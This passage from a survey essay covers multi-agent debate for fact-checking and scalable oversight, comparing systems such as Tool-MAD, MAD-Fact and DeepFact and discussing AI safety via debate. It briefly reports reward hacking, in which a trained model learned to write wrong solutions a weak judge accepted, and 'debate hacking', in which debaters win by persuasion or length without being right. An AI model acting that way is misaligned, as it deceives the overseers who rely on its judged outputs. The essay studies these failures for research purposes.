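Sun and colleagues also varied the minimum number of rounds from zero to three. Accuracy was generally best with one or two and fell with three. They tested this on the same samples they used for their main HaluEval results, so their choice of two rounds may partly reflect quirks of those samples.

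### Cost and length

Sun et al. list the number of calls as one limitation, because it makes the system slow and expensive. Verification alone takes seven calls per claim, or more than 1,600 for 233 claims. They also note that agents partly repeat the previous agent's opinion, as the Leader did in the gpt-3.5-turbo transcript. They attribute this to prompts that differ in little except the role, and expect stronger models to do it less. Their experiments date from the ChatGPT era, and current models are much stronger.

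None of the paper's experiments used a long or chaptered document. The FacTool responses averaged fewer than five claims each, less than a tenth as many as the investment memos described earlier. The paper alone therefore cannot show whether debate works on long reports. In its design, each debate covers one claim and its snippets, so no agent would see that chapter 1 of the water report favours the dam and chapter 3 rejects it.

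### New searches in every round

Sun and colleagues' system fixes the evidence before the debate starts, so the agents cannot search for more if the snippets lack what they need. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets the debaters search again in every round. One debater searches a stored collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web, and each query returns three documents. From the second round on, each debater reads the other's last answer and can rewrite its own query. In one case, about the baseball player Mel Ott, the first queries found his runs batted in only for single seasons, and the verdict was "not enough info". A new query for his career total found that it was 1,860.

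The debate stops early only if the debaters give the same verdict and both answers score above 0.7 for faithfulness and above 0.8 for answer relevance, two automatic measures. Faithfulness is the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved documents support. To compute answer relevance, a model guesses which questions the answer would fit, and the program measures how close those are in meaning to the original question. If three rounds pass without an agreement that meets these conditions, a judge decides from the transcript and the scores.

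Jeong and colleagues tested it on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| Debate without evidence | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| Debate on evidence collected once | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0% | 74.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, most of the improvement came from having any evidence, and searching again in each round added three points. The gain from Tool-MAD was much larger with Llama. Using varied sources seems to matter more than rewriting queries. GPT-4o-mini averaged about 63 percent when both debaters used the same tool, eight points lower than when they used different tools. Rewriting queries added at most 2.5 points on any dataset, or five claims in 200. On FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, accuracy rose until the third round and dipped slightly in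 the fourth.

Jeong and colleagues did not test a single agent that reads both sources, or a vote among independent agents with the same tools. Their single-agent baseline searched only one source, so the second source could account for much of the apparent benefit of debate.

Tool-MAD's extra conditions for stopping are sensible, because agreement among agents that have read one another is weak evidence of truth. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct. On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the judges were unanimous 39.5 percent of the time before they saw one another's opinions and 95.2 percent after one round, but accuracy changed by less than a point. Asking the judges to reconsider without showing them any other opinions produced about four-fifths of the rise in unanimity. Shu tested code, not factual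 claims, and none of the judges had a Skeptic's instructions, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any rule that ends a debate at the first agreement.

### Against a vote, and at equal cost

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) did compare a claim-checking debate with a vote. The comparison used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset built from the work of fact-checking organisations. Each claim can receive one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence or conflicting evidence. Two agents debate the claim using the same fixed evidence, and a moderator judges the debate.

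Debate with GPT-4o as moderator judged 75.8 percent of claims correctly, using the evidence that human fact-checkers had used. A single GPT-4o agent scored 64.2 percent and a vote among three scored 71.2 percent. But two GPT-4o agents working together reached 75.2 percent, so discussion between agents seems to have helped more than assigning them opposing sides.

An untrained moderator tended to avoid taking sides. When Llama 3.1-8B moderated using automatically retrieved evidence, it wrongly called the evidence conflicting in 26.2 percent of the cases where another verdict was right, about twice the rate of a single agent. Its error rate also rose in later rounds, though harder claims probably take longer to debate. He et al. then trained the moderator on synthetic debates. This reduced the false "conflicting" verdicts to 1.5 percent and, with the fact-checkers' evidence, raised accuracy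 from 68.6 to 83.4 percent. A single Llama model trained to check claims without debate scored 80.4 percent, so most of the improvement comes from training. Sun et al.'s agents avoid neutral verdicts only because they must call every claim true or false, however thin the evidence.

*VeRA* (2026) reports the largest recent gain for debate as a checker, though it tested answers to problems, not factual claims. It compares a single GPT-5.2 judge with a debate on 195 candidate answers, running each three times. The judge accepted 23 to 26 wrong answers per run, while the debate accepted two to four. The debate also rejected fewer right answers. However, it used up to 25 model calls per answer, compared with one for the judge, so the extra calls may explain part of the gain.

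Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, matched the budgets more closely and gave every method the same evidence on 300 AVeriTeC claims. They tested a "Tribunal", in which an advocate and a challenger each propose quotations that bear on the claim. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing what the proposer wanted it to prove, and the program derives a verdict from the quotations that survive. This tests whether dividing a check among opposed roles is better than repeating it, though it is not a full debate because the advocate and the challenger never answer each other.

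With Qwen 3.5 9B, a small 2026 model, in every role, a single judge was right on 186 claims, a vote of five on 196 and the Tribunal on 164. The vote and the Tribunal used similar numbers of tokens. The Tribunal scored lower mainly because it gave no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge had got right. When Pavlíček and colleagues used the Tribunal's verdict where there was one and the single judge's otherwise, the total rose to 195, one fewer than the vote.

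The Tribunal's program checks that every quotation occurs in the evidence, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant to the claim. In a second test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages and left only passages written for other claims. The Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. For example, it refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365.

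## Debates with a judge about long source texts

In the claim-checking systems above, agents argued over one sentence and a handful of snippets. In other experiments, agents read whole stories and articles, thousands of words long, but they still defended a short answer, usually one of two options, and a judge picked one. These experiments don't test debate about long reports, where the answer itself is long and therefore harder to debate.

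### Narrowing a dispute to one point

*AI safety via debate* proposes a form of debate meant to let a judge settle a question without reading everything relevant to it. The agents take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the agents don't need to lay out every argument. One attacks the weakest step in the other's case, the other defends it with smaller steps, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can check.

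For example, suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate how many primes there are up to 100. There are 25, with 15 below 50 and 10 above. Alice falsely claims that there are 26, with 15 below 50 and therefore 11 above. Bob knows the second count is wrong and challenges it. Alice must now split her 11 between two smaller ranges. At least one of her new counts must be false, and Bob challenges that one. After about seven halvings, one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range up to a billion would take about 30 halvings.

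The paper applies the same idea to a proof thousands of pages long. One agent, the critic, claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake, and the other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They argue about that step until they reach an inference simple enough for the judge to evaluate. Because the critic has claimed that this lemma is the first mistake, it can't switch to attacking a different lemma when the argument goes badly.

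The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier as the judge. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won 74.4 percent of the games, or 88.9 percent if the liar had to name its false digit in advance. A finished report may constrain its author in a similar way, because the author cannot change the text during the debate.

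### When the answer is 100 pages long

The 2018 paper also considers answers that are too long for the judge to read. Its example is a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, the policy in which central banks create money to buy bonds. Each agent would submit its answer at the start, and the agents would then reveal only small parts of either answer.

This would work only if the revealed parts are genuine, since the judge cannot see the rest. The opponent must also be about as capable as the author, and must have read the whole summary and found its worst flaw. The agents must be able to reduce that flaw to something the judge can assess from the revealed parts. Finally, the judge must let one proven flaw count even if the author argued well on other points. The paper left long answers to future work.

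*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a debate might go for a large change to a computer program. A reviewing agent says that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single call to an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge can then check the version without reading the program.

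In the ideal case, the judge has to read remarkably little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let one agent write out every step of a computation while the other either accepts it or points to one faulty step. For a computation of m simple yes-or-no steps, the judge needs at most

log₂ m + 3

bits: the location of the disputed step, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. The proof relies on everyone knowing in advance how the steps fit together, and on each step being checkable from its two inputs alone. Some sentences in a report are like this, but whether the report leaves out an important topic is not a property of any one sentence.

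### Stories and articles the judge could not read

The best-known experiment on long sources, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Two debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. For three rounds, the debaters defended opposite answers to a question about the story, in at most 150 words per turn. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. The main baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single agent arguing for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time.

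| What the judge had | Language model as judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story | 92.5% | 89% |

The last human figure comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do at least as well on the questions in their own study. With the language model as judge, debate closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story.

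Much of this gain seems to come from the quotations. The model judge did worse when debaters could not quote the text, because lying became easier, and it did best when it saw only their quotations, without arguments. Extra rounds did not help it. The debaters may therefore have helped mainly by finding the few passages that mattered. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had made a weak case, often with poorly chosen quotations. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for questions that need far more evidence, such as a body of scientific literature.

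*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and a program again checked their quotations against it. Three of the four judges did better with debate than with consultancy or no help, but all four did best when they read the article themselves.

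On the five text-only sets without an article, debate had little or no advantage over answering directly. GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not improve significantly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after reading a debate between copies of itself. Debate was more useful when an agent chose which answer to defend and chose wrong. Judges then caught the mistake far more often if an opponent argued back than if they heard only a consultant. Letting the agent choose is closer to how a report is written, since its author is more likely to be mistaken than to be arguing for an assigned falsehood.

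### Judges who see the same material

Both 2024 studies hid texts from the judge to imitate a gap in ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that missing information is a poor substitute for missing ability, because a well-informed judge can still believe a lie too sophisticated for it to detect. Several other 2026 studies hide no source text.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems. A critic, also run on the stronger model, stated whether it agreed with each answer and why. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's average F1 score by 7 to 16 points over showing it only the stronger model's defence of its answer, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other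 two, the critic made no difference. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a critic no better than the judge adds little. One critique provided most of the benefit, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect.

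People may gain more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments. The participants were selected so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy did not improve it. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that drop may be due to chance.

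Debate can also serve as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the trained model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent.

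In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. They list summaries of long documents among the tasks that most need this kind of training, but they tested only mathematics. The limit would matter more for a report, because a critic can raise an objection or two in 150 words but cannot review several chapters.

### How debaters game the rules

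The long-winded critic won even though it was not right. Chen and colleagues call this "debate hacking" and attribute it to the payoffs described earlier, which reward debaters for persuading a judge or agreeing with each other.

In one model, competitive debate is "cheap talk", a game in which debaters can send any message, true or false, without penalty. In one possible equilibrium, the judge ignores the debaters, who then gain nothing by being informative. In the worst equilibrium, the debate does not help the judge, whose error rate is exactly R(X₀), the lowest achievable with the information X₀ it had before the debate. A real judge can do even worse, because invented evidence and a confident tone may mislead it.

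Agents in a consensus debate have a different fault, which is that they drop disagreements the judge should have heard about. If M is everything the agents could tell the judge and Φ(M) is what survives their search for agreement, then

R(X₀, Φ(M)) ≥ R(X₀, M).

An ideal judge cannot do better with less information, and it does worse if a disagreement it doesn't see would have changed its verdict. In the experiments, strong agents gave up correct judgments to agree with weaker partners.

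The proposed remedy is collaborative debate, in which each agent is instructed to supply evidence the other missed, concede correct points and look for weaknesses in its own claims. A program checks quotations by exact match, and the agents debate only if their first answers differ. Chen and colleagues tested this on detecting mistakes in single responses by GPT-4, using the F2 score, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding every mistake. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B as debaters, the average scores over ten runs were 62.1 for competitive debate, 82.1 for consensus debate and 83.5 for collaborative debate. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. When GPT-4o-mini was paired with the weaker Mistral Small, collaborative debate scored 79.4, lower than GPT-4o-mini alone.

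Collaborative debate therefore improves only modestly on consensus debate in practice, and the theory overstates its advantage. The theory assumes that collaborative agents want to inform the judge, but prompting them to do so doesn't guarantee it. It also compares the best equilibrium of collaborative debate with the worst equilibrium of competitive debate. The much larger gap between competitive debate and the other methods is better supported, and it is a reason not to simply tell one agent to attack a report and another to defend it.

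### Arguments too large to check

Debate can also fail because nobody can find the flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, but neither has enough computation to find the flaw. For example, the water report might forecast demand by adding up 400 local estimates and reach a total that is plainly too high, even though each estimate looks reasonable by itself. The critic knows the total is wrong but cannot identify a faulty estimate, so it loses a debate that requires it to point to one.

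Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes that requirement. The prover splits its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover cannot find an unreasonable probability, the estimator wins. The estimator can therefore express doubt about the 400 estimates without knowing which one is wrong.

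Some correct arguments lose because the method accepts only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. A sound recommendation to build the dam would fail if it depended on dozens of cost estimates being almost exactly right. The guarantee is purely theoretical so far, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct an earlier version of their main theorem because their definition of stability had introduced an error.

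### From one flaw to a whole report

If an agent claims that a report has no errors, a critic can refute the claim by finding one, however long the report is. Narrow disputes settle this kind of claim best, but it is rarely the claim that matters. Suppose a report makes 300 factual claims, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A debate that worked perfectly at deciding whether such reports are free of errors would reject about 95 percent of them, including many good ones. The judge needs to know whether the errors are serious, which depends on how much of the report relies on them.

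Surviving a dispute is also weaker evidence than it seems. With a perfect critic it would certify the report, because the critic would have found any error. Now suppose that the critic exposes an error in 90 percent of flawed reports and never succeeds against a sound one. The probability that a surviving report still has an error is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.66.

So about two-thirds of the reports that pass this very good critic would still contain an error. The dispute may have concerned a single sentence, and the judge has no direct evidence about the rest. Checking every claim separately would provide some evidence, but it would take much more work.

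Contradictions between chapters suit debate better. A critic of the water report can quote the conflicting verdicts on the dam from chapters 1 and 3, and the defender can answer only by quoting a passage that reconciles them. The report has no such passage, and the judge can see the contradiction from two lines of text. This works only if the critic has read both chapters and noticed the conflict.

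An omission is harder to prove because there is no passage to quote, and a tool that checks quotations cannot show that an idea is missing from a report. A one-sided account can therefore mislead a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which many human judges made mistakes because a lone consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

A critic can instead name the omission, with a claim such as "The report never gives the Arn's flow in its driest year." The defender can refute this with a single quotation, so if it fails to produce one, the judge has some reason to believe the critic. How strong that reason is depends on how well the defender searched. The judge may want to search the report as well, keeping in mind that the report could describe a drought without using the word.

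Even then, the critic has shown only that the report omits a fact, and the omission may not matter. To decide that it is a fault, the judge needs evidence that the fact is available, such as the river authority's flow records, and a standard for what the report should contain, such as the engineers' list of fourteen facts. The debaters could then argue about a single item on the list. If they disagreed about how many items the report covers, they could settle the count by halving the list, as Alice and Bob did with the primes.

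Without such a list, the judge has to decide how important the missing fact is. A critic can show that the dry-year flow bears on the choice between chapters 1 and 3, but the judge must still weigh drought against everything else the report could have added. A critic can always name another missing topic, so a judge with no standard could fault any report. *AI safety via debate* describes a more general form of this problem, which is that a debate follows one line of evidence, while many judgments combine several. It suggests that one agent summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. According to the paper, this should work when the considerations simply add up, as items on a list do, but it is unclear whether it would work in other cases.

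The critic must also know about a topic to notice that it is missing. If the author and the critic are copies of one model and neither thinks of drought, the debate will not cover it.

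## From checked claims to a checked report

An obvious way to extend claim-checking debates to longer texts is to split the text into atomic claims, debate each one, and add up the verdicts. In *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this and compared it with checkers that don't use debate. The approach keeps every debate short, and debate has its best results on short questions. But the checker's mistakes accumulate over hundreds of claims, and each claim loses the surrounding text that helps give it meaning.

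### Clerk, jury and judge

MAD-Fact takes its roles from a courtroom. An agent called the clerk splits a response into atomic claims, leaving out advice, opinions and other uncheckable content. A jury of three agents then debates each claim for two rounds. Each juror has a persona, such as a member of the public, a critic or a news author. The jurors speak in a fixed order, and each can read what the others have said and what their searches have found. After the second round, a judge takes the majority verdict, true or false.

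Ning and colleagues tried three rules for when the jurors search the web:

- **Free debate:** in round 1, each juror searches only if it is unsure of its verdict. In round 2, the jurors respond to one another without searching.
- **Mandatory search:** every juror must search before it speaks in round 1.
- **Adaptive debate:** each juror decides for itself whether to search in round 1. If all three then agree, the debate ends. If they disagree, they must search before round 2.

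The system combines the verdicts into a score for the whole response, giving more weight to important claims. To set the weights, three strong models answer the same question, and the system merges their claims into a reference list. A claim from all three models has a weight of 4, a claim from two has a weight of 3, and a claim from only one has a weight of 2.

Let A be the total weight of the claims in the response that the jury accepts, B the total weight of those it rejects, and G the total weight of the reference list. Then

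weighted precision = A / (A + B)

weighted recall = min(A / (γG), 1).

The constant γ is at most 1 and allows for redundant items in the reference list. With γ = 0.8, a response reaches full recall once its accepted claims account for 80 percent of the list's weight. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall.

For example, suppose the reference list for a question about a city's water has five claims, with weights 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2, so G is 15. A response covers three of them. The jury accepts the claims with weights 4 and 3 and rejects the one with weight 2. The weighted precision is 7/9, or 78 percent, although the jury accepted only two of the three claims (67 percent). The weighted recall is 7/15, or 47 percent, with γ = 1, and 58 percent with γ = 0.8.

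### Results against SAFE and FIRE

Ning and colleagues compared the jury's verdicts with those of two single-model checkers. SAFE (2024) runs a fixed number of Google searches on each claim and then gives a verdict. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives a verdict immediately if the model is confident. Otherwise it writes a search query, reads the results and decides again, up to a fixed limit. This cut model-call costs by a factor of 7.6 on average and search costs by a factor of 16.5, with slightly better accuracy than earlier checkers.

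The table gives the F1 scores with GPT-4o-mini as the model and free debate as the rule. Each cell lists the score with true claims as the positive class, then the score with false claims as the positive class.

| Test set | SAFE | FIRE | MAD-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench (631 claims) | 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.67 |
| FacToolQA (233) | 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.67 |
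| FELM-WK (184) | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.64 |
| BingCheck (142) | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.73 |
| FactEval-CN (125, in Chinese) | 0.84 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.70 |

MAD-Fact has the best score in eight of the ten comparisons, including two ties. (FIRE's 0.74 on the Chinese set is probably a misprint, because its precision and recall give 0.84, but MAD-Fact leads either way.) This count overstates the advantage of debate, because most of the margins are small and both losses are on the largest set. On FacToolQA, which contains the same 233 claims that Sun and colleagues used, the recall figures convert to about 192 correct verdicts for MAD-Fact and 189 for each of the others. On the four English sets together, MAD-Fact judged about 935 of 1,190 claims correctly and FIRE about 940.

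The clearest gain is on FELM-WK, where MAD-Fact judged about ten more claims correctly than FIRE. Xie and colleagues had not split the claims in this set, in order to preserve their context, and Ning and colleagues followed their setup. Perhaps debate helps more with statements that have several parts, but 184 claims are too few to establish this.

With GPT-4o, free debate had the best or joint-best score on FELM-WK, BingCheck and the Chinese set, but never on the other two sets. Mandatory search did better on those two, tying for the best score in three of four comparisons and losing the fourth to SAFE. A user has to choose a rule in advance, and no rule beat both SAFE and FIRE in every comparison.

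### Early agreement and the second round

Adaptive debate was meant to save effort by skipping the second round when the jurors already agreed. On four of the five sets, it scored below the better of the other two rules. Ning and colleagues found that its errors came mainly from wrong verdicts the jury had agreed on in round 1. The rule then ended the debate, so nobody could correct the mistake. It also required a search only after a disagreement, so a jury could agree on a wrong verdict without looking for any evidence.

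In one of the free debates, a second round corrected a unanimous wrong verdict. The clumsily worded claim was that the MMR and chickenpox vaccines are live but weakened versions. All three jurors rejected it in round 1 because they thought the wording might suggest that the vaccines cause disease. Adaptive debate would have stopped there, with the wrong verdict. In round 2, the juror playing a member of the public decided its objection was a fuss over details and withdrew it, and the other two then withdrew theirs.

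Replacing three GPT-4o-mini jurors with a mix of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku slightly lowered the F1 score for false claims on all four sets tested. The mixed jurors misled one another more often and had more trouble agreeing.

Ning and colleagues also ran a version "without debate", in which each juror speaks once before the vote. The number of correct verdicts fell from about 118 to 108 of 142 on BingCheck and from about 192 to 187 of 233 on FacToolQA, which is some evidence that a second round helps. But this doesn't show whether debate beats simple voting, because the jurors still read the earlier speakers and take only half as many turns as in the full debate. Testing that would require a vote among six jurors who judge the claim independently.

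Searching mattered more than debating on FacToolQA, where removing the search tool reduced the correct verdicts to about 176. The quality of the evidence can limit any checker of this kind. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a checker modelled on FIRE judged 30 of 63 general claims correctly, compared with 24 for a checker that searched only once. On 55 claims about climate, it got 31 right and the single-search checker got 33. When given evidence selected by human annotators, the same model got 55 of the general claims and 39 of the climate claims right.

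### How long the answers are

The texts in these tests are much shorter than a chaptered report. FacToolQA averages fewer than five claims per response and Factcheck-Bench about seven. The jurors also received the claims already split, so the tests measure how well the jury judges single claims, not how well the whole system judges a document.

To test longer answers, Ning and colleagues built LongHalluQA, a set of 2,746 questions in Chinese. They took short factual questions from two existing sets, had a model collect background from the web, and expanded each question with related ones. For example, "Which is the largest ethnic minority in China?" becomes a question that also asks about the group's culture. In a sample of 100 questions, the answers were 9.4 times as long as answers to the originals. At that ratio, a 20-word answer would grow to about 190 words, which is enough for several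 claims but not for chapters that depend on one another.

The MAD-Fact paper uses LongHalluQA and an English set to rank nine models with its method, not to test whether debate improves the ranking. Its closest check on whole answers compares the weighted F1 score with two human raters' judgments on 50 English questions; the correlation was 0.70. The reported significance level is consistent with a correlation calculated from only nine data points, one per model. The score may therefore rank models reasonably well, but this result is little evidence of how accurate the score is for a particular answer.

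### How errors accumulate

Adding up verdicts can mean requiring every claim to pass, as Sun and colleagues did when they judged whole responses. Suppose that a checker accepts each true claim with probability r and that its mistakes are independent. It then passes a text of n true claims with probability

rⁿ.

Debate accepted 80.8 percent of the true claims in the FacTool test. At that rate, an entirely true answer with five claims passes only 0.808⁵ ≈ 34 percent of the time. A checker that accepts 99 percent of true claims would pass an entirely true report of 200 claims 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent of the time. To pass that report half the time, a checker would have to accept about 99.65 percent of true claims.

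Debate accepted 12 of the 23 true responses (52 percent), somewhat more than this model predicts. With so few responses, luck could explain part of the difference, as could their varying length. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because claims from the same response share a topic. If a search misses the relevant page for one claim, it may miss it for the others too. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 96 of the 500 claims in 100 true answers with five claims each. About 66 answers fail if the rejections are spread at random, but only 32 fail if each failed answer contains three of them.

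In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) accounted for this clustering when they tested a checker for research reports. They calculated margins of error by resampling whole reports instead of single claims, because claims within a report are correlated. Clustering makes the all-or-nothing rule less severe than the formula suggests, but a checker that fails almost half of all true five-claim answers is still unlikely to pass a true report of several hundred claims.

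MAD-Fact avoids the rule by reporting the share of claims that pass. This is more sensible for a long text, but checking errors distort the share as well. In a report with 400 equally weighted claims, 360 of them true, a checker as accurate as MAD-Fact was on FacToolQA would accept 85 percent of the true claims and 25 percent of the false ones, or 306 + 10 = 316 claims. The report's measured precision would be 79 percent instead of 90. The rejected claims are a bigger problem for an editor who wants to repair the report, because deleting all 84 would remove 54 true claims along with 30 false ones.

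Checking those 400 claims with three jurors over two rounds takes 400 × 3 × 2 = 2,400 turns, not counting the clerk's work. That is a lot of computation, but it grows only linearly with the number of claims, and the debates can run in parallel. A single checker is far cheaper. Checking the 631 claims in Factcheck-Bench using FIRE with GPT-4o-mini cost about 63 cents, including searches, so 400 claims would cost about 40 cents.

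### What splitting hides

Judging every claim correctly does not establish that the text as a whole is right. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) give the example of a biography of "Dick Hanley" written by a Llama model. It combines the 1936 birth date of a swimmer with the 1970 death of another Dick Hanley, from American football. Each claim matches a Wikipedia page, so the biography scores 100 percent on FActScore, a widely used measure of the share of supported claims, but the man it describes never existed. Replacing pronouns with names doesn't help because the two men share a name.

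Chiang and Lee address this by grouping the claims before checking them. If a reader would take several claims to be about the same person, the method finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks all of them against that page alone. In one biography of a "John Hemming" that combined facts about three people, the score fell from 100 to 71 percent. For the two models that tended to mix people up, the method's scores were 8 to 16 percent lower than FActScore's. Chiang and Lee chose 500 names that several people share, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary writing. But a report can easily mix up two companies, two laws or two editions of a survey in the same way.

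Splitting also separates claims that conflict. The instructions in *FactReasoner* allow the extracted claims to contradict one another, because the splitter must stay faithful to the text. Suppose one chapter of the water report puts the dam's yield at 45 million litres a day and another puts it at 30 million, each based on a different engineering study. If the two claims are debated separately, the debaters could find the study behind each one and accept both.

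To find such conflicts by brute force, the agents would have to compare every claim with every other. A report with 400 claims has

400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800

pairs, and debating each one with three agents over two rounds would take 478,800 turns. If the number of claims doubles, the number of single-claim debates doubles too, but the number of pairs roughly quadruples. Most pairs have nothing to do with each other, so a program could first pick out those that mention the same thing.

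Even a complete check of the pairs would miss some conflicts. For example, a report might state that the city needs another 40 million litres a day in every year, that the dam yields 30 million a day in a dry year, and that the dam alone will prevent shortages. These claims can't all be true, though any two of them can. A report with 400 claims has more than ten million groups of three to check. Checking pairs would also miss the water report's conflicting advice on the dam, because it isn't a factual contradiction.

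Splitting a document into claims cannot reveal omissions either, which MAD-Fact's weighted recall is meant to measure. On the English questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest weighted precision of the nine models, 91 percent, but the lowest weighted recall, 25 percent, so the model that omitted the most would have come first in a ranking by precision alone. GPT-4 Turbo had slightly lower precision, 88 percent, but much higher recall, 45 percent.

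But recall is measured against a reference list that contains only the claims three models produced. If none of them produced a claim about drought, a response can omit drought without losing any recall. The weights have a similar weakness, since they depend on how many models produced a claim. A claim that only one model produced gets the lowest weight, even if it should decide the question.

### Checking claims with the report in view

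Two recent systems restore some of the lost context. Both work on the long reports that deep research agents write, though neither uses a debate to check claims. In *DeepFact*, a single agent checks one sentence at a time and first reads the whole report to find the context the sentence needs. One sentence in a report on language learning, for example, begins with "The study found", and the agent needs the surrounding text to know which study to look up.

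The agent then searches broadly for relevant documents, has a model summarise them, and asks detailed questions about each document that the summary may not answer. If the evidence is still insufficient, it repeats the process once before giving a verdict. A sentence counts as supported only if every part of it is supported.

Huang and colleagues tested this checker on 621 sentences from 15 reports, with GPT-4.1 as the model for every system:

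| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher, a deep research agent | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact | 83.4% | 88.2% |

With GPT-5, DeepFact's accuracy rose to 87.2 percent. SAFE and FIRE did worse than a checker that accepts everything, which would score about 61 percent. Part of the reason is that both judge atomic claims, and Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if any of its claims failed, so errors accumulate. If its mistakes were independent, a checker that accepts 74 percent of true claims would accept only about 41 percent of true sentences with three claims.

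It is hard to know how much of DeepFact's lead comes from context, because no experiment removed the context while keeping the rest of the system. DeepFact also reads full documents, while SAFE and FIRE read search snippets, and it gives one verdict per sentence. The answer key may also favour DeepFact somewhat, because experts revised it after reading verdicts and reasons from two versions of the same checker.

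Huang and colleagues had good reason to involve the checkers. The sentences they gave the experts to label included some with known answers, most of which contained a deliberate error. The experts, doctoral students working alone in their own specialities, judged only 60.8 percent of these planted sentences correctly. After they reviewed the verdicts of three successively stronger agents, their accuracy rose to 90.9 percent.

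This procedure resembles a judged debate, in which the expert weighs the agent's case against the existing label and the reason for it. Right answers persuaded the experts more often than wrong ones. Experts who were wrong adopted the agent's correct verdict about 80 percent of the time, while experts who were right gave in to a wrong agent only about 17 percent of the time. The judges were people, so the same may not hold for a jury of models.

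DeepFact's thorough checking costs $1.16 per sentence, which would come to $464 for a report with 400 checkable sentences. Checking related sentences in groups of ten reduces the cost to $0.21 per sentence, or $84 for the report, but accuracy falls to 76.3 percent. The checker can also miss a small error in a largely correct sentence. In one case, it accepted a list of sets of "multi-hop" questions (ones that require several steps), although one of the sets consists mostly of single-step questions.

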